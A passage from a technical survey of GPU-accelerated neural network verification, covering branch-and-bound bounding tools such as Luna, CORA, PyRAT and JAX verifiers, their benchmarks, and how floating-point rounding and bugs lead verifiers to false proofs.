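Clipping every unstable neuron often takes more time than it saves. On one CIFAR-10 network, the search visited 6,109 subproblems per property and took 4.2 seconds without complete clipping. Clipping 20 neurons per layer, chosen by their BaBSR score, reduced the count to 4,462 in about the same time and let the program verify two more properties. Clipping all of them reduced the count to 1,882 but nearly doubled the time to 8.2 seconds. On lsnc, however, clipping every neuron was fastest. Clipping every neuron can also require too much memory, because the arrays grow with the product of subproblems, neurons and constraints. With 1,000 subproblems, 65,536 neurons and ten constraints, a single 32-bit array takes 2.6 GB.

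### GEAR: the same search for optimisation

GEAR, the nonlinear optimisation solver from the first section, uses the same batched search to find the smallest value of a function subject to constraints.

This is harder than verification partly because a verifier compares its bounds with a fixed threshold, while an optimiser must first find good solutions to determine which boxes it can discard. GEAR runs a separate gradient-based search for solutions on thousands of boxes at once, starting from points derived from its bounds.

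The constraints also have to affect the bounds. Zhou, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the task of minimising $x$ on $[0, 1]$ subject to $x \ge \tfrac12$. The answer is ½, but a bound on $x$ alone stays at 0 for every box that contains 0, however small the program makes it. GEAR adds the constraint with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits:

$$x + \lambda\,(\tfrac12 - x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

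With $\lambda = 1$ this is ½ everywhere, which is the exact answer. GEAR replaces a nonlinear constraint with its linear lower bound. Positive combinations of these bounds can also prove that a box contains no permitted point, and GEAR uses clipping to shrink the boxes that remain.

GEAR solved 16 benchmark problems that none of the six other solvers in the comparison could solve. All 16 contain exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric functions. GEAR does not accept integer or unbounded variables. It also needs its own relaxations for products, quotients and powers, because the relaxations that suffice for neural networks are too loose for GEAR.

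### Growth, settings and licences

A complete search of a network with $U$ unstable ReLU neurons may have to examine up to $2^U$ subproblems, one for each combination of signs. The unclipped search on lsnc processed about 1.2 million subproblems per second. At that rate, a full search over 40 neurons would take about ten days, and each additional neuron would double the time. A GPU twice as fast could handle only one more neuron in the same time in the worst case. Tighter intermediate bounds can matter more than raw speed, because proving ten neurons stable in advance would shrink the worst case by a factor of 1,024.

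The right settings also vary by benchmark. Since R2026a, MATLAB users can run α,β-CROWN on PyTorch and ONNX networks through a support package. For ACAS Xu, MathWorks reproduces the developers' configuration, which sets 17 options. This configuration turns on input splitting, starts with plain CROWN, switches to α-CROWN if the search runs long, and allows 10,000 restarts for the attack. The options also depend on how the user has prepared the network. MathWorks had to change one because its networks' outputs have the opposite sign, and it had to rescale the weights and inputs to match the competition's versions.

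α,β-CROWN still relies on Gurobi for some problems. On smaller networks, it can pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, with tight intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version requires a Gurobi licence for certain benchmarks, and they also list a licence for NeuralSAT.

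## Later toolkits: Luna in C++, CORA in MATLAB, PyRAT and the JAX verifiers

At the 2024 and 2025 competitions, the top two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, computed their bounds with auto_LiRPA. The library runs only in Python, so a verifier written in C++ or MATLAB has to start a Python interpreter to use it. Other groups have since rewritten this kind of bound propagation in C++ and JAX, while CORA and PyRAT instead run zonotope computations on the GPU.

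### What α-CROWN leaves to the programmer

LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in about 20,000 lines of C++. It uses LibTorch, the C++ version of PyTorch, for its tensor operations, so it computes large matrix products with much the same code as auto_LiRPA. Other C++ programs can link to Luna directly, and they are building it into Marabou, a C++ verifier. Luna can tune slopes only for ReLU so far. It also doesn't support softmax or products of two computed values, which Transformers need.

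The α-CROWN algorithm tunes slopes by gradient steps, but the programmer must decide which bounds share a set of slopes. Luna labels each set with its ReLU layer and the layer where the backward pass started, so two passes that cross the same ReLU layer can use different slopes there. This helps in the earlier examples, where the lower bound on $y$ needs slopes of 0 and the lower bound on $v$ needs slopes of ½. The number of sets grows quickly with depth. In a network with six hidden ReLU layers, the final pass crosses all six and the passes from the hidden layers cross between zero and five, which makes 21 sets instead of six. Luna also tunes lower and upper bounds separately, which doubles the number.

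Luna limits the memory this takes by creating slopes only for unstable neurons. It starts the slopes at the values plain CROWN would choose. At each step, it recomputes both the intermediate and final bounds, which auto_LiRPA doesn't do by default, then adjusts all the slopes together to improve the sum of the final bounds.

Tuning everything together has a drawback. A step that improves the final bounds may loosen some intermediate bounds, and looser intermediate bounds can make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore remembers the best lower bound found so far for each hidden neuron, $\ell_{\text{best}}$, and combines it with the newly computed bound $\ell$:

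$$\ell_{\text{used}} = \underbrace{\max(\ell_{\text{best}},\, \ell) - \ell}_{\text{treated as a constant}} + \;\ell.$$

If the best bound is −1 and the new one is −1.4, the program uses −1, the larger of the two valid lower bounds. A plain maximum would give the same number, but its derivative with respect to the new bound would be zero, so it could not be used to improve the slopes that produced that bound. PyTorch treats the first part of the formula as a constant, so it computes the gradient as if the program had used −1.4. Because the program used a different bound, a step may fail to improve the final result. Luna handles upper bounds the same way, with a minimum.

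LeCates and Wu list graph traversal as another choice that distinguishes Luna. Luna uses the same counts as auto_LiRPA to decide when to visit a node. They argue that a simple reverse topological order would not be enough where paths meet, because it might process a node before all its dependents have finished. This is incorrect for a program that visits one node at a time, because a reverse topological order places every node after all the nodes that use it. Counting is a standard way to produce such an order.

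A breadth-first walk without counts would fail in the skip-connection example, where $v = s - p$, $p = x_1$, and $s$ depends on the input through two further steps. The walk would reach the input through $p$ before processing the ReLUs. Every reverse topological order avoids this by putting the input last.

One of Luna's automated tests checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every test network, but CROWN's bounds are looser on some networks. With LeCates and Wu's rule for ties, CROWN's lower bound on the first section's network is −2 and IBP's is 0, so the test would fail on that network unless Luna also keeps the IBP bound.

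### Luna against auto_LiRPA

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on the 11 of 16 regular-track benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025 that Luna supports. Both tools ran 20 steps of slope tuning with the same learning rate and otherwise kept their default settings, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. On 40 CPU cores, Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA for 1,887, whether or not those bounds proved the property. CIFAR-100 accounts for 70 of the 87 instances in the gap. On an A100 GPU, both tools returned bounds for every instance.

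Luna and auto_LiRPA produced output bounds of similar average width. On the CPU, Luna's were narrower on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on two. The largest difference was on linearizenn, a set of networks that approximate controllers, where the average width was 43.4 for Luna and 48.5 for auto_LiRPA. The tuned intermediate bounds may account for some of this difference. On ACAS Xu, the average width of almost 900 obscures the most important differences, which are on instances with widths below 1. The competing scores are close together on these instances, so a small change could decide the proof. The tools agree closely on wider instances.

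Luna was faster on average on every benchmark, but much of the difference is start-up time. On two tiny networks, for which bounding takes almost no time, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. The middle columns below subtract these figures from the CPU times. All times are average seconds per instance:

| Benchmark | Parameters | CPU: Luna | CPU: auto_LiRPA | CPU less start-up: Luna | CPU less start-up: auto_LiRPA | GPU: Luna | GPU: auto_LiRPA |
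|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safenlp | 4,000 | 0.47 | 5.10 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| sat_relu | 100–35,000 | 0.51 | 5.13 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 8.92 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 1.23 | 6.77 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.79 | 13.08 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 1.41 | 6.19 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| metaroom | 466,000–7.4 million | 1.68 | 5.30 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.11 | 9.07 |
| linearizenn | 203,000 | 2.96 | 6.59 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.95 | 11.92 |
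| collins_rul_cnn | 60,000–262,000 | 3.57 | 5.78 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 9.33 |
| malbeware | 102,000–1.5 million | 4.26 | 5.30 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 7.70 |
| cora | 575,000–1.1 million | 8.37 | 9.53 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
| tllverifybench | 17,000–67 million | 18.63 | 45.03 | 18.1 | 40.2 | 14.45 | 21.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 44.88 | 136.59 | 44.4 | 131.8 | 13.32 | 25.37 |

On safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, start-up accounts for almost the entire gap between 0.47 and 5.10 seconds. On five of the middle-sized benchmarks, auto_LiRPA apparently computed its bounds faster than Luna once it was running. LeCates and Wu noticed that auto_LiRPA was faster on some instances of collins_rul_cnn, and they suggest that its special code for common types of property may be responsible. Luna may also do more work per step, since it tunes the intermediate bounds. On the two slowest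 benchmarks, Luna has a real lead and is two to three times as fast on the CPU.

LeCates and Wu put Luna's advantage on the GPU at roughly two to three times, although the averages range from 1.5 to 3.8. Much of this advantage also comes from start-up time. Both tools were slower on safenlp with the GPU than without it, by 1.8 seconds for Luna and 3.3 for auto_LiRPA, probably because each process has to initialise the GPU first. Each tool's shortest average GPU time gives a rough upper limit on its start-up time, 2.3 seconds for Luna and 7.7 for auto_LiRPA. Subtracting these limits leaves 12.2 and 13.5 seconds on tllverifybench, where large matrix products take most of the time. These times are close, as one would expect from two programs that share the same matrix code. The difference is larger on CIFAR-100, where 11.1 and 17.7 seconds remain.

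CIFAR-100 and tllverifybench were the only benchmarks on which the GPU sped up both tools. It also sped up Luna on collins_rul_cnn, malbeware and cora. Neither tool ran faster on the GPU for any benchmark whose networks all have fewer than 60,000 parameters, while the CIFAR-100 networks have at least 2.5 million. Parameter count is otherwise a poor guide, because metaroom has networks of up to 7.4 million parameters and still ran faster on the CPU. CPU bounding time is a better predictor. The GPU sped up Luna on every benchmark where bounding took about 3 seconds or more on the CPU.

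These averages understate the gain on CIFAR-100. They include only instances that both tools finished, so the CPU figure covers the 100 instances with the smaller network, while the GPU figure also covers the larger network.

Start-up time also matters less in a branch-and-bound search, which starts the process once and may then bound millions of subproblems. A GPU can therefore be worth using even on ACAS Xu. The VNN-COMP organisers measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and allow for it in the time limits, so tools do not lose points for slow start-up.

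### Batches of zonotopes in CORA

CORA's verifier, which runs in MATLAB, uses the same batched zonotopes as its training method. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes how the verifier pushes one zonotope per subproblem through the network, with one matrix product per affine layer for the whole batch. The forward pass computes the intermediate bounds, so the verifier doesn't need a backward pass from each hidden layer.

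The result is a batch of output zonotopes, each with a centre $c$ and generators $G_j$. Suppose an output is unsafe if it satisfies all the inequalities $Ay \le b$. A subproblem is proven if at least one row $i$ has

$$A_i c - \sum_j |A_i G_j| > b_i,$$

because the left-hand side is the smallest value of $A_i y$ in the zonotope. If no row passes this test, CORA looks for a counterexample. Each output point of the zonotope comes from particular generator weights, and some of these weights also describe the input. CORA can therefore take an extreme point of the output zonotope, read off the matching input and run the network on it. In the first 50 rounds on safenlp, this found 647 counterexamples, while a standard attack that takes one gradient step found 257. The paper calls this 60.3% more, but 647 is about two and a half times 257.

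The shared weights also let CORA discard safe inputs without splitting. In the first section's network, the output zonotope is

$$y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2,$$

with each $e_i$ between −1 and 1. To prove $y \le 2.5$, the program only has to examine inputs that could give $y \ge 2.5$. The error terms add at most 1, so these inputs have $x_1 \ge 0.5$. On the smaller box, both hidden inputs lie in $[-0.5, 2]$, and a new forward pass gives

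$$y = 1.6x_1 + 0.4 + 0.2e_1 + 0.2e_2 \le 2.4,$$

which proves the property. The search by neuron splits in the previous section needed five subproblems for the same proof. CORA's refinement resembles relaxed clipping in Clip-and-Verify, which also uses the output bound to shrink the input box.

With several inputs, the remaining set is usually a box cut by slanted planes. Finding its exact limits would require solving two linear programs per dimension, so CORA uses a formula that considers one constraint at a time and gives slightly wider limits. Koller and colleagues compared the two methods on 45 ACAS Xu instances. Verification averaged 823 seconds and 277.0 subproblems with exact limits, and 1.0 second and 277.6 subproblems with the formula.

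Refinement reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. On tllverifybench, whose networks have only two inputs, it removed few subproblems and nearly doubled the time, from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds. It helped more on networks with more inputs. On safenlp, whose networks have 30 inputs, the average time fell from 1.6 to 0.3 seconds, and the share of instances CORA solved rose from 80.8% to 89.2%. On the image benchmark cora, the average time fell from 4.9 to 0.1 seconds, and the share solved rose from 40.0% to 81.1%, entirely because CORA found more counterexamples.

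The choice of split had a larger effect on ACAS Xu. CORA estimates how much each input range and each neuron's error contribute to the size of the output zonotope, the same quantity that its training method penalises. If we ignore changes in the slopes, $x_1$ scores 0.82 in the example, each neuron's error scores 0.20 and $x_2$ scores 0, so CORA would halve the range of $x_1$. This rule needed 620 subproblems per ACAS Xu instance, compared with 8,580 for an older rule based on the network's gradient.

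Koller and colleagues also measured what the GPU and batching gained together, on a laptop with 8 GB of GPU memory:

| Setting | ACAS Xu: longest time | ACAS Xu: solved | safenlp: longest time | safenlp: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, one subproblem at a time | 40.1 s | 95.7% | 14.7 s | 83.1% |
| GPU, batches of 128 | 7.3 s | 99.5% | 2.0 s | 86.8% |
| GPU, batches of 1,024 | 6.9 s | 99.5% | 1.5 s | 89.2% |

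The longest times cover only the instances that every setting solved. The GPU was about six times as fast on ACAS Xu and ten times as fast on safenlp. No CPU run used batches, so part of the speedup could come from batching rather than the GPU. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 subproblems helped little on ACAS Xu, probably because few instances produce enough subproblems to fill the larger batch.

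### How the generators fill the memory

A zonotope for a layer with $d$ neurons and $m$ generators takes $d \times m$ numbers, and a batch multiplies this by the number of subproblems. ACAS Xu needs little memory because its networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives at most 305 generators. The generators for the last hidden layer take up to 61 KB for one subproblem and 62 MB for 1,024.

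Images need much more memory. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, so at a layer of 65,536 neurons the generators take 0.8 GB for a single subproblem. If a tenth of that layer's neurons are unstable, the ReLU adds 6,554 generators and another 1.7 GB. A GPU with 8 GB could hold three such subproblems. CROWN's final backward pass, with nine score differences, takes about 2.4 MB per subproblem at a layer of this size. A search that keeps its intermediate bounds fixed, as α,β-CROWN normally does, can therefore run far larger batches on image networks.

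Running time grows even faster than memory use. Koller and colleagues give the time for one pass as proportional to the number of layers times the cube of the number of generators. For subproblems waiting in the queue, CORA stores only the lower and upper limits of each input instead of the generators. These limits take 25 KB for a CIFAR-100 image, whereas a square generator matrix for the inputs would take 38 MB. CORA rebuilds the zonotope when it processes the subproblem.

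*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to verify language models.

### Merging generators and adding constraints in PyRAT

PyRAT, which the French research centre CEA has developed since 2019, limits the number of generators directly. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives the complexity of a zonotope operation as at least proportional to $d \times m$. When the number of generators, $m$, exceeds a user-set limit, PyRAT merges some of them. The resulting set may be larger than the original but always contains it, so the analysis stays sound. For example, if two neurons have errors of $+e_1$ and $-e_1$, with $e_1$ between −1 and 1, their sum has no error. If merging replaces these with independent errors, the error in the sum can range from −2 to 2.

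PyRAT always computes IBP intervals alongside the zonotope and keeps the tighter limits for each neuron, which takes little extra time. It can also constrain the zonotope so that each unstable neuron's ReLU output $h$ is at least 0 and at least its input $z$. In the example network, the plain zonotope gives $y \ge -1$. With the constraints $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$, PyRAT can subtract non-negative multiples of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from $y$. Since $y = h_1 + h_2$, multipliers of 1 leave 0, so $y \ge 0$. PyRAT finds the multipliers by gradient steps, much as β-CROWN does.

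Lemesle and colleagues tested how much this extra precision helps on ACAS Xu and on a CIFAR-100 network with 2.5 million parameters. The CIFAR-100 runs used a GPU and had a limit of 100 seconds per property. Times are totals over the whole benchmark:

| Analysis | ACAS Xu: proven of 186 | ACAS Xu: time | CIFAR-100: proven of 100 | CIFAR-100: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 27 s | 0 | 100 s |
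| Constrained zonotopes | 42 | 137 s | 8 | 262 s |
| Constrained, splitting inputs | 138 | 2,921 s | 8 | 8,216 s |
| Constrained, splitting neurons | 83 | 11,022 s | 32 | 6,277 s |

Plain zonotopes with input splits proved 133 ACAS Xu properties in 3,377 seconds, so the benefit of the constraints outweighed their added computation there. On linearizenn, where the properties are easier, both versions proved all 58 true properties, but plain zonotopes took 123 seconds and constrained ones 192. On CIFAR-100, adding the constraints and neuron splits raised the number of proved properties from zero to 32. Attacks disproved another 12, which left 56 undecided. Lemesle and colleagues say the heuristics for choosing neurons and the speed of each analysis both need to improve.

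PyRAT can store its arrays in NumPy, which runs on the CPU, or in PyTorch, which can use a GPU. It can select between them based on the number of inputs, because its developers found NumPy faster for small matrices. PyRAT cannot control the rounding direction on a GPU, so using one removes its protection against rounding errors.

Lemesle and colleagues also report a project with 224-by-224-pixel images, which required GPU support and lower memory use. The networks were produced by certified training and had 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them robust to small changes for more than 90% of the test images.

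### JAX and the cost of fixed shapes

JAX is a Python library from Google that can trace a function, record its basic operations and turn them into another function. These transformations can compute derivatives, apply the function to a whole batch, or compile it for a CPU or GPU. Bound propagation fits this design well because it also replaces each operation with a rule, in this case one that computes bounds.

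Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) implement interval analysis as a JAX transformation in *immrax*. Users can combine it with JAX's other transformations to compile a bound computation, run it in parallel on a GPU or differentiate it. The toolbox is mainly for control, and its case studies include a vehicle steered by a neural network and the control of a swinging pendulum under uncertainty. The older jax_verify library from DeepMind applies the same principle to neural networks and offers both IBP and CROWN-style bounds.

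The following code computes the IBP upper bound on $y$ for one box, then turns it into a compiled function for a batch of boxes:

```python
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

W = jnp.array([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]])

def upper(l, u):
    mu = W @ (l + u) / 2
    rho = jnp.abs(W) @ (u - l) / 2
    return jnp.maximum(mu + rho, 0).sum()

bound_all = jax.jit(jax.vmap(upper))
```

For the box $[-1, 1]^2$ the result is 4, as before. Compilation can merge several simple operations into one step on the GPU. In a backward pass, for example, the program chooses a slope for each coefficient, multiplies the two and adds up the constants. Without merging, each operation reads a large array from memory and may write another.

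Array sizes must be fixed before compilation. If `bound_all` runs on 1,000 boxes and then on 999, JAX compiles it again. In the previous section's PyTorch search, `signs[upper > 2.5]` keeps only the undecided subproblems. JAX cannot compile this line because the size of the result depends on the computed bounds. A JAX verifier can run such steps outside the compiled code, or keep the array at a fixed size and mark the rows that no longer count. It can also pad each batch to the next power of two. Batches of up to 1,024 subproblems then have only 11 possible sizes, but nearly half the rows may be empty.

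The restriction also affects which networks a tool can read. Ladner and colleagues describe Agate, an early JAX verifier by David Shriver that combines IBP with input splitting. Agate supported most common ONNX operations but not those whose output size depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing.

Bright, from the University of Kent, is a branch-and-bound verifier written in JAX. It implements the same kinds of GPU bound propagation as α,β-CROWN and is designed so that researchers can easily replace the rule for choosing splits. It can also pass selected subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. So far, it handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Competitions evaluate whole tools, so their results cannot show how much Bright gains from compilation.

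### Exact sets on the CPU

NNV and nnenum use star sets. A star set is like a zonotope, except that its weights can be subject to any linear constraints. This lets the tools handle ReLU exactly. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, they split the set where the input is zero and process the two parts separately.

In the example network, this gives four pieces. On the piece where both hidden inputs are positive, $y = 2x_1$ and the inputs satisfy $x_1 \ge |x_2|$, so the maximum is 2. The other pieces give no larger value, and the analysis finds the exact range $[0, 2]$. The same pieces describe every counterexample to a false property. For $y \le 1.5$, the counterexamples include all inputs with $x_1 > 0.75$ and $|x_2| \le x_1$. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV can construct and plot such sets, whereas an attack returns single points.

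The number of pieces can double with every unstable neuron. Each piece has its own constraints, and the program has to solve linear programs to bound its neurons. Pieces with different numbers of constraints do not form one regular array, so they suit separate CPU cores better than a GPU. At the 2026 competition, nnenum ran on the machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. It combines the exact analysis with several approximations that need less computation, and its 2026 version uses less memory for convolutions.

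NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, first searches for counterexamples. It then tries increasingly precise star-set analyses until one proves the property or time runs out. Only one of its methods uses a GPU. This method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, and scales to larger networks but gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. The same group's *n2v* reimplements NNV in Python with PyTorch and solves its linear programs in batches with HiGHS, an open-source solver.

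Koller and colleagues compared CORA on their laptop with nnenum's results from the 2024 competition. On ACAS Xu, both solved 185 of 186 instances. On the cora benchmark, CORA solved 81.1% and nnenum 14.4%, mainly because CORA found 128 counterexamples and nnenum only 6. nnenum proved slightly more properties there (20 to 18), but CORA proved more on the convolutional metaroom networks (90 to 44) and on tllverifybench (15 to 2).

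## When the verifier is wrong: rounding errors, bugs and how they are caught

Comparing tools by how many properties they solve assumes that their answers are correct. A verifier can be wrong by declaring a false property proven or by reporting a counterexample that does not violate the property. False proofs are more dangerous because they can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. Both kinds of error can come from rounding or bugs.

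### Why a correct proof can fail in 32-bit arithmetic

The formulas of bound propagation describe a network that computes with real numbers, but most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A network with one hidden neuron shows the difference:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}), \qquad y = h - 2^{24}, \qquad x \in [0.5, 1].$$

With real numbers, the hidden neuron is always active and $y = x$, so $y$ is at least 0.5. Even IBP can prove that $y > 0$.

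A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$, it can represent only even whole numbers. The computer therefore rounds $x + 2^{24}$ to $2^{24}$ for every $x$ in the region and returns $y = 0$. The property fails on every input, although the proof had a margin of 0.5. Running the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic would not help, because it would only bound the real-number network more accurately.

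Trained networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, so their rounding errors are usually much smaller. Small errors can still break assumptions behind the bounding rules. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which never decreases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at 15.0000029. Rounding raises the denominator at the larger input, so the denominator grows by more than the numerator. An IBP rule that evaluates SoftSign only at the ends of the interval from 15 to 15.0000029 would return a lower bound above its upper bound.

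### Inputs that break verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can invalidate proofs about ordinary trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. Their networks were small convolutional classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack has three steps:

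1. Take a test image that MIPVerify proves robust, and dim it until the proof only just succeeds. Dimming it by less than a further 10^-7 would make the proof fail.
2. Find the input in the region around the dimmed image where the correct class has the smallest lead. Repeated queries to the verifier determine this lead to within 10^-7.
3. Change small tiles of that input at random, by up to 2 × 10^-7 per pixel, and keep the changes that reduce the lead. Repeat this up to 1,000 times without leaving the region.

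If the lead becomes negative when the real network runs, the input disproves the verifier's claim. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch:

| Implementation | MNIST: proofs broken, of 32 | CIFAR-10: proofs broken, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix product | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix product | 1 | 7 |
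| GPU, implicit matrix product | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It did best against the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. In 18 cases, the network already misclassified the input from step 2. These rates do not measure how often ordinary proofs are wrong, because step 1 picks images at the edge of what the verifier can prove.

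CROWN's bounds were too loose for this attack to produce false verifications. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones.

Jia and Rinard built a network to fool CROWN. Its first score comes from a single ReLU neuron, and its second score is always 10^-7. They chose the biases so that, in real arithmetic, the neuron comes as close as possible to activating but never does. The second class should therefore always win, and CROWN proves that it does. But rounding can push the neuron's output above 10^-7, and they found inputs that changed the class on all five implementations. A user might not notice the tiny margin, because further layers can scale the scores up to an ordinary size.

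*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* also describes networks crafted so that rounding makes the computed robustness wrong.

### What the tools guarantee

GPUPoly uses outward rounding, which protects a verifier's own bounds from rounding errors. In the one-neuron example, this method gives $[2^{24}, 2^{24} + 2]$ for $h$ and $[0, 2]$ for $y$. The interval for $y$ now includes the network's actual output of 0, so the verifier no longer reports that $y > 0$.

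This works because the calculation follows the same order as the network. CROWN's backward pass instead adds the two constants first, $-2^{24} + 2^{24} = 0$, and then bounds $y = x$. None of these steps needs rounding, so directed rounding leaves the interval at $[0.5, 1]$, which excludes the actual output.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this problem is general. An interval computed with outward rounding always contains the real-number result. It also contains the network's floating-point result if the verifier follows the network's order of operations. If the network may add its terms in any order, some inputs and orders give results outside the interval. On a GPU, the order can change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under these conditions. They also built networks whose behavior depends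 on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested bounded these networks correctly.

Few tools besides GPUPoly offer even the weaker guarantee. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on the CPU. LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of Luna and comparable tools hold only up to rounding error.

### Bugs and benchmarks with known answers

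Rounding usually matters only when a property barely holds, and using higher precision in both the verifier and the network reduces the problem. A programming error, however, can make a bound wrong by any amount at any precision.

Errors in a verifier are hard to notice because most benchmarks have no known answers. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a Vision Transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs were unsound, and the organisers later traced them to problems with an external solver.

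In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of its region and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin but resist attacks everywhere else in the region.

These two goals conflict, because training against a new attack tends to undo the resistance to earlier ones. The developers therefore trained on the attacks from up to 300 recent epochs together. In a test on four networks, training on only the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples. Finally, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded every counterexample those attacks found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

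A proof for any of these 206 cases must be wrong. The table lists all the networks on which a verifier gave false proofs. The ranges for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT depend on whether the search split on neurons or inputs:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs: α,β-CROWN | False proofs: NeuralSAT | False proofs: Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
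| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 1 channel | 9 | 6–9 | 3–9 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision Transformer, ε = 0.2, 1 channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision Transformer, ε = 0.2, 3 channels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each window of values with its mean. The library's code treated the step between windows as always equal to their width. When windows of width 2 move one position at a time over four values, the layer averages positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. With a step of 2, there would be no middle window. auto_LiRPA returned unsound bounds without an error message. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

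Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used this library, they made the same mistake. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct. Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs came from its use of Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs. However, neither tool proved any property on the pooling networks, even properties without a planted counterexample, so the absence of false proofs does not show that their pooling rules are correct.

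The benchmark can also miss large errors. Zhou and colleagues added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the altered verifiers on four networks. In one test, they made the verifiers drop some of the new subproblems at random, which amounts to declaring them proven without checking. The first false proof appeared only when the verifiers dropped 38% to 45% of them. When they instead shrank the input region and the intermediate bounds, the first false proof appeared only after a reduction of 26% to 50%.

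VNN-COMP adopted a version of the benchmark in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues note that every instance in that version has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably comes from a bug. The original benchmark also contained 260 ordinary instances, so developers could not assume that every property was false.

### Tests where the property is true

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built the opposite kind of test, in which any reported counterexample must be wrong. Some of their networks use pairs of neurons that share an input $s$ but have different biases $b > c$. The output is an average of terms like

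$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c),$$

plus a small positive constant. Each term is at least 0 because ReLU never decreases, so the correct class always wins. A verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately cannot see this. With $s$ in $[-2, 2]$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the best lower bound from CROWN's lines is −0.5, and the verifier has to split the problem to find the proof.

For other instances, the group used a mixed-integer program to calculate the exact distance at which a network's label first changes. It then set the radius just below that distance, so the property holds by a small margin.

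The group ran α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum on 225 robust instances. Several reported false counterexamples, mostly because of their numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the exact distance. Of the 31 instances of this type, NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly, nnenum 24 and the other three 19 each. The remaining results can include timeouts as well as wrong answers.

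In a separate test, Troxell and colleagues set the radius slightly above the exact distance, so that counterexamples did exist, and this exposed false proofs from a popular verifier that the main text does not name. The bug was in how the verifier handled "or" conditions. A ten-class classifier fails if the first wrong class wins, or the second, or any of the others, so a proof has to rule out all nine. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

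Some answers in this benchmark are less certain than others. The exact distances come from a solver that may have rounding errors, although a gap of 0.1% is probably enough to cover them. For 22 networks with polynomial activations, the group ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points to check that the decision boundary does not enter the region. This search can miss a crossing, so it is not a proof.

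### Comparing bounds with sampled runs

ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, looks for errors without needing known answers. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the computed values lie within the verifier's bounds. A value outside its bounds shows that the bounds are wrong, and comparing values with bounds layer by layer can help locate the faulty rule.

Testing random inputs would quickly expose the faulty rule for squares from the auto_LiRPA section. That rule gives $[1, 4]$ for inputs in $[-1, 2]$, but about two thirds of random inputs in that range have a square below 1.

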